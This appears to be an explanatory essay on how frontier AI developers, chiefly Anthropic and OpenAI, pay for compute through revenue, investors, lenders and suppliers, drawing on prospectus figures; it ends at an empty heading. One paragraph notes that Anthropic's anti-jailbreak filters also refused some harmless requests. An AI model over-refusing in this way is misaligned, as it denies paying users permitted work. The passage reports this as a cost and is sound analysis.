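# How frontier AI companies raise money: revenue, trust, investors and spending on safety

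## What frontier AI costs and where the money comes from

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They all need computing power, or compute, to train models, run experiments and answer customers' requests, and at this scale that requires data centres full of specialised chips. Spending can far exceed revenue. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors, lenders and suppliers cover the difference.

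### Four costs

A final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. It is the cost that outsiders discuss most, and it is a fairly small one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share for the research group Epoch AI. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had not disclosed the cost of each final run, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the number of arithmetic operations that each model's training required:

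cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × fraction of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in the main phase of training. Final training runs came to about 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was about 10%. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% if its video models are left out. Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs.

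The other spending is on experiments, which include small trial runs, generating artificial training data, basic research, and models that are never released to the public. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure its method works before committing to a long and expensive run. A rival that learns which methods worked could in principle avoid much of this cost, which should worry anyone who financed the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings at the two Chinese companies, but the evidence was inconclusive.

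Serving customers, which engineers call inference, costs more as they use the model more, whereas one more user of ordinary software costs almost nothing. A customer who uses an AI model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, according to an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A heavy user on a flat $20 subscription can therefore use more computing power than the fee covers, so providers limit usage on subscriptions and charge many businesses by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes.

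Staff are the fourth cost. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of accounts published for parts of 2025, staff made up about 15% of MiniMax's total expenses and 23% of Z.ai's, while research compute made up 45% and 59%. These figures include pay in shares, which uses no cash. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending.

Research also competes with customers for the same chips, so the company can't sell the chip time it uses for safety experiments. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of heaviest customer use, a source told Axios (*AI's compute wars*, 2026). Its managers meet daily to divide compute among model development, internal use and customers, according to the episode notes for *Krishna Rao* (Invest Like the Best, 2026).

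### Paying before earning

Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) explains that an AI company signing a compute deal usually buys reserved chips, network capacity and storage. Someone else has to build the data centre. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and then only $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The owner spends most of the money before the first customer arrives, so it will want a tenant who has promised to pay for years. Under this kind of promise, called a fixed or take-or-pay commitment, the tenant pays whether or not it uses the capacity. The Information notes that financing and building the infrastructure can take years, so the tenant has to sign long before it knows what its own customers will want.

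Those customers commit to much less. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company has been offering businesses lower prices if they agree to minimum spending over several years, which moves part of the risk to those businesses.

An invented company, Larch, shows the size of the problem. Larch has revenue of $100 million this year and expects it to triple annually, reaching $900 million in two years. The data centre it needs will take two years to build, so Larch signs a contract now for $600 million of compute in the year the building opens. Half of this compute will serve customers, with each dollar supporting three dollars of sales, and the other half is for research. Staff and everything else will cost $150 million.

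| Yearly growth | Sales customers want ($m) | Sales Larch can serve ($m) | Compute bill ($m) | Staff and other ($m) | Cash left ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 400 | 400 | 600 | 150 | −350 |
| Triples, as forecast | 900 | 900 | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Quadruples | 1,600 | 900 | 600 | 150 | 150 |

If sales only double, more than half of the serving chips stand idle and Larch is $350 million short. It must then ask investors for money in the same year its growth has disappointed them. If sales quadruple, Larch has to turn away $700 million of business or find more chips, and taking them from research would use up over three-quarters of the research compute. Even when the forecast is right, the half of the bill that goes to research earns nothing until the resulting models are on sale.

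Larch's growth rates are plausible. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told an interviewer that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Revenue that grows 2% a week multiplies about 8 times in two years, while at 3% a week it multiplies about 22 times. In the transcript *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Rao said that a company that buys too much compute goes out of business, and one that buys too little cannot serve its customers or stay at the frontier.

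Buying too much compute is more dangerous than buying too little, because it can bankrupt a company. A company that is short of capacity can limit use, delay new customers or pay more for scarce compute, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic buys costlier short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if a company bought $1 trillion of compute a year and then earned $800 billion, nothing could prevent bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei therefore prefers to risk having too little compute to meet demand.

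### Who provides the money and what they want back

Revenue is what customers pay for the product, and it gives them no claim on the company's future. Young companies often quote annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If Larch takes in $12 million in December, its annualised revenue is $144 million, even if it took in only $100 million over the year. Free cash flow is a stricter measure, equal to cash from operations minus spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings or raise money from outside.

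Shares are pieces of ownership in a company. Buyers have no right to repayment and hope that the company will become more valuable. Selling shares raises money for the company only if the shares are newly issued. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, offers about 801 million new shares and about 24 million from existing holders. Anthropic receives nothing from the sale of the existing holders' shares.

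A lender, by contrast, gets interest and repayment on fixed dates and gains nothing extra if the company becomes enormously successful, so lenders pay most attention to what could go wrong. They often ask for collateral, meaning property they can seize and sell if payments stop. Convertible notes start as debt and can turn into shares, which protects the holder somewhat if the company disappoints and provides a share of the gains if it does well. These notes can also distort a company's accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's huge reported loss for early 2026 to a rise in the value of such notes, while the business itself was bringing in cash.

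Suppliers provide credit too. A chipmaker or cloud company may lease out equipment, accept payment over time, or offer credit support, which is a promise to cover some of a lender's losses if the AI company stops paying. In return, it sells more chips or cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, but they also own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Some of the borrowing never appears as the AI company's own loan. Instead, a landlord or a special-purpose vehicle (a separate legal entity set up to own the asset) borrows against the AI company's promise to pay rent. That promise lets other companies finance the capacity, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

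The cost of capital is the return that investors and lenders require before they provide money. For a loan, it is mostly the interest rate. For shares, it is reflected in how much of the company the existing owners must give up. If investors value Larch at $3.5 billion after the deal, the existing owners give up 10% of the company in a $350 million share sale. At half that value, they give up 20%.

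### Independent developers and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which can fund it from the profits of an established business. When DeepMind wants a larger training run, it has to persuade Alphabet's management rather than outside lenders. Management may want better products across the whole group and can wait longer for a return than a lender can. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, and their cloud partners own virtually all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

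A parent company's money is also limited. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of five large technology companies, including Alphabet, would exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year. As a group, they would then need to use savings or raise outside money.

This arrangement also makes it harder to study how trust affects an AI company's access to money. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) notes that Alphabet does not publish its transfers to DeepMind. DeepMind's last published revenue, for 2020, included payments from Alphabet for internal services at prices the group could set freely. Researchers therefore have to rely mainly on independent companies, especially Anthropic, which has published a prospectus.

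### Five kinds of trust

Trust here means willingness to rely on a company, and customers' trust affects revenue most directly. A bank that lets an AI model read its files relies on the provider to keep them private and to keep the service running. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. For Larch, a small loss of customers' trust could mean that sales double instead of tripling.

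Lenders charge less interest when they are more confident of being repaid. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that in one financing of chips for Anthropic, lenders accepted 5.75% on debt that the chip company Broadcom had promised to support, and required 8.5% on debt without that promise. On Larch's $350 million shortfall, the difference would add $9.6 million a year in interest. Part of the difference arises because the supported debt is also repaid first. The lower rate also reflects trust in Broadcom at least as much as trust in Anthropic, so a low rate alone does not prove that lenders trust the AI company.

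Shareholders' trust in a company determines the price of its new shares and how long it can run at a loss. The longer an AI company takes to make a profit, the greater the risk for its backers, as another Fortune article (2026) observed. Shareholders can differ in what they trust a company to do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct alongside shareholders' financial interests. A buyer of its shares may like that arrangement or may simply expect growth to make up for it.

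Governments buy AI, regulate it, and influence other buyers. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had lost the government's trust over a restriction that some customers might find reassuring. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

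Of the kinds of trust that matter here, the public's affects funding most indirectly. Most people don't lend to AI companies or buy their shares, but they vote, and politicians who hear from worried voters can restrict models or refuse permission for data centres. Either would reduce future revenue, so investors who expected it would ask for a higher return today. But investors may not expect it, or may not care. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes investors putting large sums into AI while voters grow alarmed.

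### Does money pay for safety or crowd it out?

Safety spending is the money, staff time, compute and forgone revenue that a company uses to reduce harm from its models. Forgone revenue is easy to overlook. Anthropic built filters against prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. In an early evaluation, the filters cut the success rate of these prompts from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). They also used a meaningful amount of compute and refused some harmless requests, each a small disservice to a paying customer.

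One hypothesis is that commercial success and safety reinforce each other. Revenue and investment fund safety researchers and their experiments. Their work makes models more dependable, which attracts customers and makes accidents rarer, and lenders and shareholders accept a lower return because they see less risk. If this is right, companies that earn trust should be able to raise money more cheaply, and safety spending should grow along with revenue.

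The opposing hypothesis is that the need for money crowds safety out. This could happen at Larch without any ill will. In the bad year its contract fixes the compute bill, so it can only cut from the $150 million for staff and everything else, which includes its safety researchers' pay. Delaying a model for further tests would postpone income while the rent stays due. In the very good year, safety experiments use chips that customers are waiting for. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to its rivals. If this hypothesis is right, safety spending should shrink, at least relative to everything else, when cash is short or competitors are close.

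Anthropic's history fits both readings. Fortune reports that its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products, and they then built a very large commercial business themselves. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critique of Anthropic, argues that the company loosened its policy on when to pause development in several steps, each at a higher valuation. The sequence is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that higher valuations caused the changes. Anthropic's valuation was climbing throughout, so almost any policy change would have come at a higher one. The critique also notes that the policy reserved a right to revise its commitments from the first day.

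The two hypotheses may each hold for a different kind of safety. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, because they would bear the loss. Harm to strangers, such as a cyberattack someone else carries out with the same model, is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction and the price doesn't reflect it. A company can therefore provide excellent safety for its customers but spend too little on protecting everyone else, and its revenue and interest rate might not reveal this.

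## Company accounts: how revenue and investment pay for training

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its share sale, and added results for July to September a week later. Until then, outsiders relied on leaks and estimates, as they still do for OpenAI. The 2026 figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), but a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus.

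### What Anthropic's revenue covered

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Running the business cost about $17.0 billion, which left an operating loss of $693 million. An operating result excludes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments, so it is a good first measure of whether customers' payments cover the cost of the work. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists the main costs as $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for staff, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Other costs make up the remaining $1.7 billion.

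The compute figure covers both serving customers and research. Palazzolo puts the company's margin at 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and if it held for the whole half-year, serving them cost about $2.4 billion. The other $6.5 billion of compute was then mostly spent on research, including training.

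| First half of 2026 | Cost ($bn) | Revenue left ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | – | 16.3 |
| Compute to serve customers | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| Staff | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Other costs | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Remaining compute, mostly research | 6.5 | −0.7 |

After paying all its other costs, Anthropic had $5.8 billion of revenue left for its $6.5 billion of research compute, enough to cover about 89% of it. Many of the staff are also researchers. Counting all staff costs as research overstates research spending, but it would raise the total to about $9.7 billion and the share covered by revenue to 93%. Figures are rounded.

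The 85% margin is the least reliable number in this calculation. Galileo Research (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on serving customers had risen from 38% to just over 70%. If the margin was 70%, serving customers cost $4.9 billion, research compute cost only $4.1 billion, and revenue covered 83% of that research compute. The shortfall is $0.7 billion at either margin, because changing the margin only changes how the same total compute spending is split between serving customers and research.

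Anthropic's half-year total combines an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter with an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Some of that profit may have come from a temporary discount. SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June, according to Analytics Drift's *Today's signal*. The full rate is $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic recorded the lower payments as they fell due, a discount of about 40% would account for the entire second-quarter profit.

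Anthropic made an operating loss again in the third quarter, of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. It blamed $5.0 billion of costly short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, which is unrelated to the cost of AI, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### What the investors' money was for

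Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, despite the operating loss. It spent $482 million on long-lived assets, and Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that this left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. About half of the gap between the operating loss and the cash from operations comes from $2.2 billion of pay in shares, which counts as an expense but uses no cash. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement in its cash flow to the timing of customers' payments and its own payments to suppliers. That part may not recur, because delaying a bill only moves the payment to a later period.

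So in those six months Anthropic did not need investors' money to pay for training. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Tully puts these holdings at $122 billion, but $131.7 billion matches the separate amounts for cash and investments. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has spent very little of what it raised.

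Most of the money Anthropic had raised from investors was new. It raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in late May, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private businesses. It had little time to spend either sum. Anthropic relied far more on investors' money in earlier years. In the first half of 2025, its revenue of $1.16 billion covered only half of its $2.33 billion compute bill, and it also had salaries to pay.

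The money Anthropic raised in 2026 is mainly for computing capacity that it has promised to pay for but mostly doesn't use yet. About $70 billion of these payments is due in the twelve months after September 2026. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, they would bring in $68 billion over that year. Costs other than compute, excluding shares and donations, would be about $18 billion. Anthropic would then be roughly $20 billion short, which its savings could easily cover.

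The following years would be much harder. Sacra reports about $448 billion of commitments due before 2031, an average of about $116 billion a year after the first twelve months. If sales stayed flat, the savings would run out around the middle of 2029, giving Anthropic under three years to find more customers, renegotiate its contracts or raise more money. The share sale would extend this somewhat, since the new shares would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees at the price range Anthropic proposed in November.

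### An $80 billion loss that used no cash

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, calls it one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Nearly all of the loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments, and it grew because investors valued the company more highly.

For example, a start-up worth $1 billion might borrow $100 million with a note that can convert into a tenth of its shares. If new investors then value the start-up at $3 billion, the noteholder's tenth is worth $300 million. If the start-up carries the note at its current value, it must record the $200 million increase as a loss, although no money has left its bank account. The debt disappears when the note converts into shares.

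Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, which changed the value of its notes and related instruments by $72.4 billion. Franzen found another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. These amounts and the operating loss add up to slightly more than the net loss, so other income must have offset about $1 billion.

Revaluation probably explains most of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss for 2025. Epoch AI estimated the company's total spending that year at $9.7 billion, according to Awesome Capital (2026), which is far too little to produce such a loss. In the third quarter of 2026, revaluation accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss.

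Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already, and it makes sense to ignore the charge when judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills. A large net loss of this kind is weak evidence of financial distress. The charge still matters to existing shareholders because it measures how much the early financing cost them. Noteholders will own shares worth far more than they paid, and the other owners will hold a smaller portion of the company.

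### What adjusted profit leaves out

Anthropic prefers a measure it calls adjusted operating income, which was $1.62 billion in the first half, or 10% of revenue. This measure excludes the cost of share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, but it deducts training costs, which makes it stricter than some profit figures quoted for AI companies.

Leaving out share-based pay makes sense when estimating how long the cash will last, but less sense when estimating what the business costs to run. Anthropic's $2.2 billion of share-based pay over six months works out at more than $400,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. If the shares became less attractive, Anthropic would have to pay more in cash or lose people. Existing shareholders already bear the cost, because their stake in the company shrinks with every share given to an employee.

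Whether a company makes a profit can depend on the measure used. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. That 15% is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, but by the standard measure Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, had forecast a profit above $1 billion for the quarter, which proved correct only by the adjusted measure.

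### Should profit exclude training?

A more generous measure of profit leaves out training costs. Galileo Research, citing financial documents leaked to The Wall Street Journal, wrote in May 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI were close to an operating profit by this measure. That roughly fits OpenAI's 2025 results. The company had an operating loss of about $21 billion and spent about $19 billion on research and development, so the rest of the business lost about $2 billion.

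The argument for this measure is that training resembles building a factory. The developer pays once, before the model earns anything, and then sells access to the model for months. If each new model costs more than the last, the company can lose money every year even though every model is profitable. In the hypothetical example below, each model earns twice what it cost to train, after subtracting the cost of serving customers.

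| Year | Earned by current model ($m) | Training next model ($m) | Reported result ($m) | Result without training ($m) | Result after current model's own training ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | −100 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 600 | 900 | −300 | 600 | 300 |

Each model earned twice what it cost to train, but an investor who saw only the reported result would think the business was getting worse. The example justifies only the last column, which subtracts each model's training cost from that model's own sales. The column that leaves training out makes the business look twice as profitable as it is, and would still show a profit if each model earned back only half of what it cost to train.

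Leaving training out of a company's costs would be fair only if the company could stop training and keep its revenue. Anthropic evidently doubts that it could. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. Many customers use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work to whichever model is currently better, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. Training that a company must repeat every few months to keep its customers is closer to a running cost than to an investment.

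The answer might be different if every developer stopped training at once. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) argues that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if AI models stopped improving, because many people and businesses have yet to adopt them. Profit without training costs is therefore a better guide to an industry-wide pause than to a pause by one company. Even in an industry-wide pause, developers would not save money immediately, because they would still owe rent on the chips they had reserved for research. They would save money only if they could use those chips for paying customers or rent them to someone else.

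The measure also depends on how a company divides costs between research and serving customers, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic's first-half profit before research compute is $5.8 billion if its margin on serving customers is 85%, and $3.4 billion if the margin is 70%. Because both activities use the same chips, a company could improve the figure by assigning more of the chip costs to research.

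The fairest approach would be to deduct the cost of training a model from that model's sales, but someone would have to decide how long the model will sell and which failed experiments to count as part of its cost. Companies following US accounting rules generally avoid this problem by recording research as an expense in the year they do it. This makes a fast-growing developer look less profitable than it is, but understating profit is safer than overstating it for a lender or anyone else who needs to know whether the company can pay this year's bills.

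### OpenAI

The writer Ed Zitron's reporting made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The accounts showed $13 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs and a net loss of $60.4 billion. The costs included about $19 billion for research and development and nearly $6 billion for sales and marketing, Stan reports. Almost half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier.

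OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent $2.80 per dollar in the first half of 2025 and $1.04 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's revenue did not quite cover the $15 billion it spent on everything except research and development, so investors in effect paid for all of its research. Anthropic's customers paid for most of its research in 2026. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because the periods differ and 2026 was a much better year for selling AI.

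OpenAI did better in its latest quarter than in 2025, but it was still far from a profit. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that third-quarter revenue had almost tripled in a year to $10 billion, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On these figures OpenAI spent about $2.10 per dollar of revenue, but adjusted figures leave out some costs, so the real improvement on 2025 is probably smaller. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, which is more than the $40 billion of revenue it would make in a year at the third quarter's pace.

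Investors have been willing to fund this. OpenAI raised $122 billion early in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. If it used up cash at the rate of its adjusted loss in the third quarter, that amount would last a little under three years. Anthropic's savings would last about as long with flat sales, but OpenAI is using up its money now, while Anthropic would do so only if its growth stopped.

OpenAI also plans to list its shares. In June 2026, according to Stan, it was preparing to file its prospectus confidentially, which lets the regulator review the document before the public can read it. By July the company had reportedly put off the listing until 2027, Brookhart and colleagues wrote, so the public may have to wait some time for accounts as detailed as Anthropic's.

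### SpaceX and the Chinese developers

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and now runs it as a division alongside its rocket and satellite businesses. The division was losing more than $6 billion a year in mid-2026, according to the data company PitchBook (2026). Before the acquisition, xAI's annualised revenue was under $1 billion, according to You and Bye. Customers were therefore paying for only a small part of its work, and SpaceX's other businesses or its investors had to cover the rest.

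These losses may soon be harder to interpret. SpaceX also collects rent from Anthropic, a competing AI company, which comes to $15 billion a year at the full rate. If SpaceX counts this rent as income for its AI division, the division could report a profit without gaining any new customers for Grok.

MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong, have a similar pattern of costs at a much smaller scale. Compute for research and serving customers made up 57% to 70% of total spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic in 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown, as relayed by Awesome Capital. Epoch AI also reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A Chinese developer therefore has much less customer revenue to put towards a training run.

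### Why annualised revenue figures are hard to compare

Headlines about AI companies mostly use annualised revenue. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion. Sales grew so quickly that weekly sales at the end of the year were about twice the year's average.

Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts the annualised figure of $65 billion reported in July 2026 into monthly sales of about $5.4 billion. The $65 billion is the revenue Anthropic would receive over a year if monthly sales stayed at that level, not money it has already earned or that customers have promised to spend.

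Sales through partners cause a larger problem. Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company, which keeps part of the price. You and Bye explain that Anthropic counts the full amount the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30. Anthropic's method records $100 of revenue and $30 of costs, while OpenAI's records $70 of revenue. The developer has $70 to spend on chips either way, but its reported revenue is over 40% higher under Anthropic's method.

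This difference led to two figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that it had reached $70 billion. Axios then reported in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that someone had adjusted the figure upwards to count partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. By OpenAI's usual method, it was about $50 billion. If the adjustment explains the whole difference, partners kept the extra $20 billion that customers paid, so OpenAI could not have spent it on training.

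Anthropic's apparent lead over OpenAI depends on the method used. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October. That is 60% more than OpenAI's $50 billion and about 14% more than $70 billion, though the dates are a month apart. The accounts have the same problem, so Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $10 billion either. Operating profit and cash flow are better for such comparisons because the partner's share cancels out.

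Annualised figures also tend to reach the public through leaks, often when a company is raising money and has reason to choose a flattering month. In December, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly. Two months is too short a period to show whether growth has stalled, particularly when nobody outside the company knows which days the figure covers.

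### Growth in revenue and in compute spending

According to estimates by You and Bye, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. These totals mix the two methods of counting partners' sales. This distorts the growth rates less than the levels, but the combined growth rate is probably somewhat too high because Anthropic grew faster and uses the method that gives larger figures.

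Compute spending has grown quickly too, by about four times a year at Anthropic and three times at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's accounts show how the balance between sales and compute has changed:

| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | 0.43 | $0.09 |
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | $0.50 |
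| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

In 2023, investors paid for nearly everything at Anthropic. Revenue overtook compute spending only in the past year, and the trend reversed in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter and compute spending rose 78%. Expensive short-term capacity caused much of the reversal, and Anthropic expects to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. Price cuts and discounts on new models also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

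The reversal shows how quickly the balance can change, though one quarter doesn't establish a trend. If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling each year while its revenue only doubled, revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $1.72 to $0.86 within a year. Investors would again have to pay part of the compute bill and all of the other costs. You and Bye note that revenue cannot triple every year for long, since at that rate it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Developers will therefore eventually have to slow their spending on compute or find someone else to pay for it.

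### Future demand

Anthropic's customers have committed to relatively little future spending. Usage-based charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue not yet recorded, less than its sales in the third quarter alone.

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Their spending could keep growing, but they may already have moved most of the suitable work to AI. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue, and any of them could switch to another model. On a smaller scale, Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

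Managers also find demand hard to predict. OpenAI's internal revenue target for 2025 was $10 billion, and it made $13 billion. Dario Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic had planned for sales to grow tenfold in a year, but they grew at a rate of eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026, Analytics Drift reports. Both companies underestimated their sales, but a company that can be wrong by this much could also sign contracts for compute based on an overestimate.

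Accounts also don't show how much of a company's revenue it ought to refuse. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than the company's operating loss of $1.26 billion over the same period. Some of these violations may be purely commercial, such as reselling access without permission, and harm nobody outside the contract. Anthropic would lose paying customers if it enforced its rules more strictly, and it would still owe rent on the chips that had served them.

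## Financing contracts: how suppliers and lenders fund compute

Some of the companies that own the chips and buildings Anthropic uses are cloud companies that also hold shares in Anthropic. Others pay for the chips and buildings by borrowing against Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

### A cloud provider that owns shares in its customer

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which cites Amazon's quarterly report. By June 2026 it had invested another $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, in turn, must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

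Amazon first builds the data centres and fills them with chips. As it delivers capacity, Anthropic can draw on a credit facility from Amazon in exchange for convertible notes or, once Anthropic is public, ordinary shares. Anthropic pays its cloud bills with money from customers and investors. Amazon counts those cloud payments as revenue and also records a gain when Anthropic's valuation rises. In the first quarter of 2026, it recorded gains of $12.3 billion, mostly on its Anthropic shares.

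Amazon owns the data centres and chips throughout. If Anthropic stopped paying, Amazon could use them itself or rent them to someone else, but it would lose a large customer just as its stake in it collapsed. By spring 2026 Amazon had paid $8 billion for the stake, which was then worth about $74 billion on paper, so most of the loss on the stake would be unrealised profit.

Google also invests in Anthropic and sells it compute. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Google could therefore withhold money in a year of weak sales, when Anthropic would need it most. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets in the public copy of the contract. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, and these strategic investors mostly hold non-voting shares.

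### A vehicle that buys chips and leases them out

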